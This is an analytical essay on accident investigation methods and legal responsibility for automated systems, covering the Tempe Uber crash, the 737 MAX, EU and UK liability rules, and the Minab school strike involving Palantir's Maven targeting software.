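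Macrae collected 48 reports and other documents about the Tempe crash, labelled the factors they mentioned, and grouped these into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. His summary of the crash suggests what these groups might cover. Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its road tests, which is an organisational weakness. It could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a fixed set of track tests, so it might not know how the software would behave. Staff who saw a danger could not halt testing, and operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible.

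These facts suggest remedies beyond better vision software and more attentive operators. For example, an outside investigator could easily check whether a company lets its test drivers stop a test. But Macrae built his framework from one crash. He also labelled the documents with existing theories of accidents in mind, so it is not surprising that he found the kinds of causes those theories describe. Investigators can use the framework to decide where to look, but they would have to try it on other accidents to learn whether the five groups are the right ones.

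### Different methods, same accident

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018) organised an exercise in which volunteer teams applied several methods to past industrial accidents. Six of the 11 teams finished. One team studied the Shell Moerdijk explosion, and its working paper (Joint Research Centre, 2018) compares four methods.

| Method | What it does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
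|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Places each person's or machine's actions on a timeline | Presents the sequence clearly and exposes missing information | Does not go far into the organisation |
| AcciMap | Links causes at levels from equipment up to government | Leads investigators to managers and regulators | Gives little help with the order of events |
| Storybuilder | Records accidents and failed safeguards in a database | Allows comparison of many accidents | Adds less when there is only one accident |
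| CAST | Examines control at every level | Gives a broader analysis and raises many new questions | Takes a long report and has no simple diagram |

Leveson carried out the CAST analysis herself. She wrote that dozens of earlier evaluations had shown that CAST provided much more useful information than other methods. Two colleagues on the team asked for proof, and one wanted to see CAST tried on the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Another colleague thought a fault tree could be very good for a technical detail, but nobody should use one to study an organisation.

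Using CAST, Leveson raised several dozen questions about the explosion that the official report did not answer. She regards this as an advantage, because the questions would have guided the original investigators. But until someone answers them, they don't explain the explosion. Leveson admitted that she knew very little about chemical engineering. Her method let an outsider ask good questions, but specialists would have to answer many of them.

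A longer list of causes isn't necessarily a better explanation. Suppose one method finds 10 factors, of which 8 contributed to the accident, and another finds 40, of which 12 did. The second method finds four more real causes, but an investigator who acts on its whole list will spend most of her effort on factors that didn't contribute. According to the Moerdijk working paper, some NTSB members criticised a CAST analysis of the Asiana crash at San Francisco for making so many recommendations.

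Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, compared AcciMap, STAMP and a model from Australia's transport safety agency that builds on Reason's Swiss cheese model. They applied each to a train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They concluded that Reason's model still offers a way of thinking about the whole system, and that STAMP may suit researchers better because of the trade-off between thoroughness and efficiency. If they are right, investigators can study the whole system without adopting Leveson's theory.

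None of this shows whether two people using the same method would agree. In the Moerdijk exercise, a different analyst applied each method, so some of the differences may have come from the analysts. The two studies of the Tempe crash also differed in both analyst and method. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) combined Reason's model with a checklist of management oversights and emphasised biases in decision-making, such as too much faith in technical solutions. Macrae's five groups differ from these findings, but he also used a different method. A better test would give several analysts the same evidence and method, keep them apart, and count how many causes they had in common.

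### Have the recommendations prevented accidents?

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings of both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Regulators also required simulator training. No 737 MAX has crashed because of MCAS since the plane returned to service, but most of these fixes are changes to components, and a good fault tree might have suggested several of them.

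Changes to the wider system have been slower. Four years after the second crash, a working group was still considering whether and how regulators' guidance should include the recommendations about human factors, according to a report by GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing's factory. A supporter of the joint-system view would expect such an accident if Boeing had repaired MCAS but not the organisation. But one accident can't show that the same weakness led to both the missing bolts and the flaws in MCAS.

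After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to share lessons from incidents, the kind of feedback that had been missing after Davis-Besse. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since. It is hard to know how much the institute contributed to this, because companies and regulators changed many other things too, and meltdowns were already rare.

A quiet period proves little about rare accidents. Suppose that some kind of accident happens at random, on average twice a year. The chance of a year without one is:

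e⁻² ≈ 0.14

Even if nobody changes anything, about one year in seven will have no such accident. The rarer the accident, the longer researchers have to wait to see whether a reform has worked.

Hospitals would be a better place to test CAST, because harm there is common. About 6% of patients suffer preventable harm, according to *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021). That is 600 in a group of 10,000, so researchers could detect even a modest improvement. They could teach CAST to some hospitals and let others continue as before. Wong considers CAST more effective than the usual analyses, which often focus on mistakes by frontline staff, but reports that lack of time and knowledge hinders its use. Even if a method works well in a university, it may prevent less harm than a simpler one that busy hospitals will use.

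### Could any accident count against the theory?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory is hard to test because its central ideas, complexity and tight coupling, are too vague to measure. He also thought the theory applied to very few accidents, and that poor management explained even Three Mile Island. The unused warning from Davis-Besse supports his view of Three Mile Island. UNIDIR's choice of examples also supports Hopkins, since a reader can apparently take an accident as evidence for Perrow's theory when Perrow does not.

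Perrow's defenders could answer that his theory makes a prediction about groups of plants, even if it can't predict when a particular plant will have an accident. Plants that are more complex and more tightly coupled should have more accidents in which small failures combine. To test this, experts would have to rate each plant's complexity and coupling without knowing its accident record. Otherwise, they might call a plant complex because it had an accident.

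Leveson's theory has a similar problem, because no accident could count against her claim that all accidents have the same root cause, an inadequate control structure. The best reply is that STAMP is a guide to asking questions, and that we should judge it by whether the answers help people prevent harm. That is reasonable, but it makes the lack of evidence about prevention more serious.

### Where to stop, and hindsight

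Reason, who did more than almost anyone to direct attention to organisations, wondered in 1999 whether investigators were looking too far from the accident for causes. The further they look, the more likely they are to find conditions that managers can't change and that many safe organisations share. Commercial pressure, for example, affects every aircraft manufacturer. Appicharla mentions other researchers who want attention balanced between organisational failures and front-line mistakes.

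Investigators looking for a failed part can also stop at an arbitrary point. Leveson cites the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who thought investigations often end with the operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person. It is easier to find out why a valve stuck than why somebody misread a dial. The investigator who blamed the Ethiopian crew for reconnecting the motor would have stopped at the operators in this way.

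Leveson and Thomas advise including in a system whatever its designers can at least partly control, and Dobbe repeats this advice. It partly answers the question of where an investigation should stop, because it makes the stopping point depend on who will act on the report. For Boeing, the system would include MCAS, the information Boeing gave pilots and the company's response to competition, but not the competition itself. An investigation for Congress should go further, because Congress controls other things, such as the FAA's powers and budget.

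Hindsight is a problem for both views. Leveson warns against phrases such as "he could have" and "she should have", since an action can look foolish only because we know how it ended. The same is true of an organisation's decisions. Once we know that MCAS was dangerous, the test pilots' concerns look like obvious warnings. To judge how obvious they were, we would need to know how many concerns people at Boeing raised about parts that turned out to be safe. Appicharla adds that people don't notice how much knowing the outcome affects their judgement, so analysts can't avoid this bias just by resolving to be fair.

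Rose's presentation was based on his MIT thesis, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, published under the name Lopes Rose. In it, he applied STPA, Leveson's method for finding dangers before an accident, to the systems involved in the crashes and found that it could address all four weaknesses in the standards. But he already knew what had gone wrong, and Leveson supervised the thesis, which weakens it as evidence that her methods would have caught the problem with MCAS. A fairer test would give analysts the original design documents for MCAS and for several systems that have flown safely, with the names disguised. If they identified the danger in MCAS and raised few false alarms about the others, that would be good evidence that Boeing could have found the danger in time.

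## Can many causes leave someone answerable?

The main practical objection to the joint-system view is that if the whole system caused an accident, managers and manufacturers may be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the system as easily as by blaming an operator. Better investigations strengthen this objection, because a manager responsible for one of 40 contributing factors can blame the other 39.

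The excuse that "the system failed" may be harder to answer than the claim that the operator was to blame. A lawyer can reply that the operator had no gauge or no time, but the system usually did fail, so there is nothing to refute. The company also holds most of the records. It can apologise for the system's failings, promise to learn from them, and leave the same people in charge. Managers may even gain by dividing the work among more suppliers, because each extra company makes it harder to trace the harm to anyone.

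Porter and colleagues describe how companies can hide behind the complexity and independence of an AI system. They argue that responsibility must lead back to people and institutions unless it can disappear. But those who believe in responsibility gaps think it sometimes does disappear, so the problem needs a practical answer. Somebody must be required to explain what happened, and somebody must be required to pay, however many causes there were.

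### An inquiry that does not blame

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty behind most air accident investigations, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States must keep investigations separate from court proceedings. They must also protect records such as cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, unless an authority decides that the case for releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.

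People who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. If a mechanic has fitted the wrong part, investigators need her to tell them within days so that airlines can check their other aircraft, whereas a trial can be held later.

The US law that keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages has a similar purpose. It excludes the board's conclusions about probable cause, but lawyers can still use the factual reports that the NTSB's investigators write. A victim's family can therefore rely on the data about a car's speed and braking, but may have to hire experts to explain why it didn't stop. The ban doesn't apply to criminal trials.

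"Just culture" is a similar idea within organisations. Staff can report mistakes without fear of punishment, unless they were grossly negligent or broke the rules deliberately. EU law on reporting aviation incidents uses the term for a culture that doesn't punish people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training". Ryan and colleagues think just culture is the basis of good safety practice and can encourage people to take responsibility. Uber's test programme lacked it, since staff felt discouraged from speaking about safety.

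Somebody has to decide which mistakes were honest, though. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who decides matters more than where they draw the line. If the employer decides, a manager who cut the number of nurses may end up judging the nurse who missed a patient. Protection from blame also makes sense for a pilot who reports her own slip, but much less for an executive who had months to consider a dangerous design. A company that promises not to blame anybody may protect both.

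Avoiding blame can also make an inquiry less clear. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England, the body that oversees the country's health service, tells investigators not to use the word "cause" because people associate it with blame and liability. They think this worry is overstated, because causing a harm is never enough by itself to make someone liable or blameworthy. An investigator who can't use the word may find it hard to tell a family why a patient died.

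Victims' families may fear that they will get neither the truth nor redress. An inquiry that promises witnesses confidentiality may withhold what families most want to know, and it can't order anyone to pay. A court can order compensation, but only if the family can prove its case without the inquiry's protected records.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB published a detailed account of Uber's failings but had no power to make the company compensate anyone. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family out of court, so no court decided whether it was liable. According to Ryan and colleagues, Uber preferred to call the case "resolved" because it did not admit liability. They consider the settlement a missed opportunity to test who is liable in civil law for accidents involving AI.

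Managers escape if the inquiry that can hold them to account never happens or comes too late to matter, not simply because it is separate from other inquiries. The families of those who died on Air France 447 had an official explanation in 2012 but waited until 2026 for the convictions, which are still under appeal.

### Deciding who must do what

Another answer is to settle people's duties before an accident, so that nobody can later claim that a task belonged to someone else. Porter and colleagues start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, a person or an institution, and the occurrence may be a decision, action, omission or consequence. They mark a machine's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from a human's. The analyst then draws lines between actors and occurrences and labels each line with the kind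 of responsibility.

They also propose four criteria for giving someone a role. The role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. For example, a company shouldn't require an engineer to deliver a product on time if she can do so only by neglecting her duty to make it safe.

Their main example is an imagined cargo ship with no crew. An operator on shore sees that it will hit another vessel but loses the connection before she can change its course. The ship switches to its own collision-avoidance software. It is raining heavily, and poor maintenance has left the ship's camera lenses covered in salt. The software can't classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die.

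Porter and colleagues' method lets us clear the operator of blame for not sending the command, because she had no way to send it. We still have to ask whether she could have raised an alarm. The shipowner could probably have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely. The manufacturer decided that the software was safe enough, although it was bound to misclassify some obstacles. We can ask about each actor's control and knowledge separately, so someone can still be answerable for an accident with many causes.

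Who pays may still depend on what is easiest to prove. Porter and colleagues expect the victims' lawyers to be tempted to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, because proving that a lens was dirty is much simpler than tracing a software error to somebody's carelessness.

Ryan and colleagues developed a notation for such maps and applied it to a program they are building. The program predicts whether a patient with type II diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A doctor uses it as a second opinion. The researchers drew a diagram of everyone who contributes, from the clinics that kept the training records to the patient in the consulting room. Then they went through the tasks with a list of prompts such as "missing", "late", "insufficient", "conflict" and "overloaded".

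| Task | What might go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics keep the records used for training | Values are missing, or the data is unevenly distributed | The developer checks the data and compensates where possible |
| Suppliers provide software tools | The tools contain unknown bugs | Someone assesses the tools |
| The developer trains and tests the program | Its prediction conflicts with the doctor's opinion | The doctor uses the program's explanation but gives priority to her own expertise |
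| The program explains its prediction | The explanation adds little | The doctor talks to the patient and relies on her expertise |

Many of the remedies turned out to be extra work for the doctor. Ryan and colleagues worry that this could overload her and lengthen consultations, and that a program meant to help her could instead increase her share of the risk, making her a liability sink.

This is the best argument for drawing the map early. Before the first patient arrives, the developer can still improve the program, and the clinic can still allow more time for each appointment. After an accident, the map's instruction that the doctor rely on her expertise would be evidence against her.

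A map can also show that nobody has a particular duty. When Ryan and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash, they knew of no legal duty on Uber to analyse the risks of its experimental system or to maintain a good safety culture, only established good practice. A map can't create the missing duty, but legislators could use it to find where one is needed.

Ryan and colleagues want companies to include these maps in a safety case, a document that argues that a system is acceptably safe. They expect courts to use safety cases too, and think that people who did their tasks diligently could use one to defend themselves. That seems fair for a careful engineer, but a careless company could use the same document to make the doctor responsible for every danger it failed to remove. A court should therefore ask whether the doctor could realistically have done what the document required.

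We don't yet know whether mapping prevents accidents. In the Tempe example, the analysts already knew what had gone wrong. The diabetes analysis uncovered some missing tasks, but the evidence that the method works comes mainly from review by experts and peers.

### Control that leads back to a person

Campaigners and diplomats were calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons before anyone had given the phrase a precise definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. It has two conditions:

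- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

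In the earlier hospital case, the program failed the tracking condition on the night the patient died, because the managers wanted it to find patients in danger and it didn't respond to the signs that he was. The tracing condition is harder to apply. The engineers understood the program but may have known little about the ward. The nurse knew she would have to answer for her patient, but she didn't know what the program could miss. The managers came closest to meeting the condition, because they had the company's written warning. If one of them had been required to understand the program's limits and accept responsibility for it, that manager would have had good reason to pass the warning on to the nurses.

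Neither condition requires someone at the controls. An automatic brake might meet both if it reliably does what its designers intend and they understand its limits. By contrast, the driver in the 2016 Florida crash had a brake pedal but didn't understand when he would need it.

One difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons count. Uber's engineers didn't want the car to brake violently at false alarms, while Herzberg needed it to brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only relevant moral reasons count, but somebody still has to weigh those reasons against each other. A single mistake also doesn't show that a machine was out of control, because every machine makes some mistakes.

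A company might also try to satisfy the tracing condition by paying somebody to sign a form. The signature wouldn't count if that person didn't understand the system, but an outsider would have to check whether they did. There may be some learning machines that nobody understands well enough. The tracing condition then favours giving up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or at least not using them until somebody does understand them. A company that used one anyway couldn't offer its own ignorance as an excuse.

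The EU's AI Act imposes a similar legal duty. Developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules would help a doctor whose hospital expects her to defer to a program, but they would do less for someone who has only a second to react and so too little time to use that authority.

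These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

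### Paying without finding a culprit

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the duty covered harm of that kind. This is difficult if a hundred people worked on the software that harmed her. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Product liability is often strict, so the manufacturer of a defective product may have to pay even if it took reasonable care. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

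The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, updates these rules and covers software. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after it is sold, and how other products that people can be expected to use with it may affect it. A court can therefore find a product defective because of how it interacts with another one.

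Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If the hospital's program was defective, the company would owe the patient's family full compensation, even though the managers' schedule and the nurse's trust also contributed. The company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the family.

However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. If a defective car hits a pedestrian while its driver is looking at a phone, the driver's fault wouldn't reduce the pedestrian's compensation, but the driver might get less, or nothing, for her own injuries.

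Complexity can even help the victim, because a company that relies on it to avoid blame may end up with the burden of proof. Once she has made a plausible claim, the company has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that she would still find it excessively difficult to prove her case after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company then has to prove otherwise.

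The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The executive in Matthias's example, who missed a meeting because a learning lift kept him waiting, would get nothing. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence preserves some of the gap Matthias described. But the relevant time includes any period when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through software updates, so the manufacturer can't rely only on what was known on the day of the sale.

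The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this date from 9 December. Under the original wording, a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither set of rules, because the old rules cover only products from before that date. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A car first placed on the market in November 2026 will stay under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes in 2030.

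### When one of the companies is bankrupt

Suppose a defective automated car injures somebody and a court sets damages at €10 million. It assigns 60% of the responsibility to the manufacturer, 30% to a software supplier and 10% to a sensor maker. The manufacturer is insolvent and can't pay anything.

If each company owes only its own share, the victim receives €3 million from the supplier and €1 million from the sensor maker, and never gets the other €6 million. Under joint and several liability, each company is liable for the whole amount, so she can claim all €10 million from the sensor maker, which then has to recover what it can from the supplier.

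How much it can recover depends on national law. If the supplier has to contribute only its original 30%, the sensor maker gets back €3 million and bears the other €7 million. If the two companies divide the bankrupt manufacturer's share in proportion to their own, the supplier bears three quarters of the total:

30 / (30 + 10) × €10 million = €7.5 million

| Rule | Supplier bears | Sensor maker bears | Victim receives |
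|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | €3 million | €1 million | €4 million |
| Joint and several; the supplier contributes only its 30% | €3 million | €7 million | €10 million |
| Joint and several; the companies divide the missing 60% | €7.5 million | €2.5 million | €10 million |

When the directive makes more than one company liable for the same damage, their liability must be joint and several. National law determines how they divide it between them, so either of the last two rows is possible.

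The sensor maker could reasonably complain about paying €7 million when it was only 10% responsible. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim had even less to do with the manufacturer's bankruptcy. The sensor maker could have checked the manufacturer's finances or asked it to take out insurance. This argument is less convincing if the sensor maker is a small company that had to accept whatever terms it was offered. The directive partly protects small software companies by letting them agree in advance that the manufacturer won't claim money back from them, but the victim can still sue them directly.

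Joint and several liability also gives companies less reason to divide their work among many suppliers. If each company owed only its own share, a manufacturer could owe less by sharing the work with firms that had no money. If it is liable for the whole amount, it has to cover what those firms can't pay. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims from a special fund.

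None of this guarantees an explanation. A company may treat damages as a business cost, or an insurer may pay them. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, but a company that settles early, as Uber did, can avoid a judgment.

### The person in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines several of these arrangements. It creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for someone who sits in an authorised self-driving car, in a position to take control, while the car drives itself. That person isn't guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as running a red light.

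According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), each authorised vehicle must have a legally responsible body, called an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, which has to keep the vehicle up to the required standard throughout its working life. The government can fine this body, order it to provide redress or withdraw the authorisation. Prosecutors can charge it if it misleads regulators about safety. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as they already do for aircraft, trains and ships. Together, the two processes might provide an explanation and a penalty, if the government gives each enough staff and power.

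The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so she could still commit an offence by being drunk. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that she chooses to leave. She loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

The most important limit concerns handovers, when the car can issue a "transition demand" that gives the user a set time to take control. When the time runs out, she generally becomes liable again, unless the car then breaches certain requirements of its authorisation. To rely on the immunity in court, she usually has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time hadn't run out. Her best evidence may be the car's own data. Lightwood (2025) noted in his statement to Parliament, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, that insurers will need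 timestamped records to determine liability. A defendant will need them just as much, and she should be able to get them without depending on the goodwill of a company that may itself face a penalty.

Drivers can't use any of this yet. The immunity depends on a system for authorising vehicles, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* reports that the rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026.

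The government has also proposed a safety standard under which a self-driving car should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology companies' association techUK, supports it as "a materially higher bar than the average driver". An agreed standard makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody knew how safe its car had to be. But the proposal describes driving behaviour and sets no numerical targets, so lawyers will still be able to argue about individual crashes.

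The law also leaves out the people who may need it most. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or the road so they can intervene immediately. The operator in Tempe and the drivers in both Florida crashes had to do this, so none of them would have qualified. In Britain, people who supervise a partly automated car will remain its drivers in law and will still face the difficulties of watching a machine that rarely fails.

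Manufacturers may have a reason to keep selling cars that need supervision. A company that applies for authorisation takes on legal responsibility for the driving, while a competitor whose car is nearly as capable can leave that responsibility with the customer. The government intends to counter this by allowing only authorised vehicles to be marketed as automated, according to the official page for its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Whether that is enough will depend on how much more buyers will pay for a car they don't have to supervise.

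## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

Two American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. Some of the military staff involved and the company that supplied their software had different ideas about whose job it was to notice out-of-date intelligence. By contrast, Britain's new rules settle in advance which company will answer for a self-driving car.

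The American company Palantir makes the software, the Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained AI to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Google was the military's first technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after protests and Palantir took its place. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that planners now use Maven to choose targets and weapons, and that it can suggest targets itself. Maven also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents.

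### How the school became a target

Most of what we know about the planning comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports their account. Satellite images confirm what they said about the building, but outsiders can't check most of the rest.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
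|---|---|---|
| Years before the strike | US intelligence classified the site as part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces | Unnamed officials |
| By 2017 | Builders had put up walls and entrances that separated the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings were visible from above | Commercial satellite image |
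| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database | Earlier Bloomberg report |
| Late February 2026 | The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
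| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours | Unnamed officials; missile fragments |

The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. People were still involved after that. The military calls the stages between finding a target and striking it the "kill chain", and these have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Maven comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews.

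The civilian-harm team at Central Command, the headquarters that carried out the Minab strike, might have raised questions about the site but did not review it. Such teams find out who lives or works near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Its reviews weren't compulsory but had become routine. Officials attributed the missing review partly to a separate decision to keep the team out of planning.

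Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) described a preliminary internal finding as the Pentagon accepting responsibility, but six months later the government had still not done so publicly. The same article gives some support to Bloomberg's account of the intelligence. It cites a *New York Times* report in which people briefed on the inquiry said that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

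### How many people died

Bloomberg reported a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. Minab's prosecutor gave the most detailed count in early April, cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

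Other totals are higher. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165. The Iranian news agency Fars gives 168, about 120 of them pupils, according to the state-aligned daily Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*. ARY News reported 168 students and 14 teachers, but may have mistaken a total for the number of students. The legal site Lawfare gives at least 175 and describes the victims as mainly schoolgirls, whereas the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls. Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Most sources that count the children separately put them at around 120, so the disagreement is mainly about the number of adults.

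### Four accounts of what went wrong

Albergotti's March article in Semafor was an early attempt to say whether AI was to blame. Pentagon officials, Palantir and United Nations investigators gave their accounts about six months later.

| Who gives the account | What went wrong | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor's sources | People missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | They are unnamed, and spoke early in the inquiry |
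| Officials in the Pentagon inquiry | Old intelligence, rushed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI combined | They are unnamed, and their report is secret |
| Palantir | The company was not responsible for the data, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault | Its reputation and contracts are at stake |
| UN fact-finding mission | The United States did not do everything feasible to check that the school was a military target | It is not a court, and its report is not binding |

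Semafor's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had built over decades. In their view, people had failed to spot the new walls or to find the school in public sources, which included a list of Iranian businesses. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake.

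This is good evidence against the early theory that an AI system had picked out the school as a new military target, but it doesn't show that AI had no part in the strike. The claim that a program could have found the school refers to a check that somebody might have run, while the Pentagon officials were talking about one that staff thought Maven was already making. Albergotti also quotes Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, who warned that people might rely too much on machines and cut short their own review.

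The officials told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from many smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one, and described a series of missed opportunities to prevent it. Their account is close to the joint-system view, although each missed opportunity was also someone's failure to act.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding also covered a strike that killed 22 people the same day, when it hit a sports complex and houses in the town of Lamerd. The mission wrote that the failure to verify the Minab target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

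"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The finding also concerns the United States as a country and doesn't settle which officials, if any, committed a crime. Still, it limits what the other accounts can excuse, because a country that attacks must check its targets and can't pass that duty to a software company or blame an old database for its failure to do so.

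### What staff expected Maven to notice

The Pentagon officials said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but they did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir's spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

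If all of this is right, Maven may have worked as Palantir had promised while some of its users relied on it for something else. In that case, the software would have passed a test against its contract. Someone could have found the problem by asking both the staff and Palantir who was supposed to check how old the intelligence was, and comparing their answers. Making the maps of duties that Ryan and colleagues recommend would require asking this question.

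Semafor's sources describe a procedure that could have made the misunderstanding worse. People would normally review the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and would ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes only if something seemed odd. Staff who expected the software to detect problems first would have had less reason to look for them, as research on automation complacency would predict. Nobody has confirmed that this happened at Minab, and it isn't clear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

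The misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, though, because the database wrongly listed a school as a military site. If somebody had corrected that entry in 2019, the school would probably not have reached Maven as a target. The failed-component view therefore explains how the error began, but the joint-system view better explains why it lasted. An analyst noticed the changes, but the note went into a system that the people choosing targets didn't use.

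Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier or that the feature would have saved the school. If the feature could read only the main database, it would have missed the analyst's note, and it would have needed recent satellite images to find the new walls.

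The feature makes Maven work more like some staff already believed it did. That should make strikes safer if staff also know what the feature can miss. Otherwise, the next error may be one they wrongly expect it to catch. American crews similarly came to trust the Patriot's software before the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Does "system failure" excuse anyone?

American officials have often used mild words for strikes that killed civilians. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites the American bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed 42 staff and patients. A general told a Senate committee that the hospital "was mistakenly struck". Four years later, Central Command described any civilian deaths from another strike as "accidental". Lawfare expected officials to call the Minab strike a "tragic accident" too. Officials could come to use "system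 failure" in the same way.

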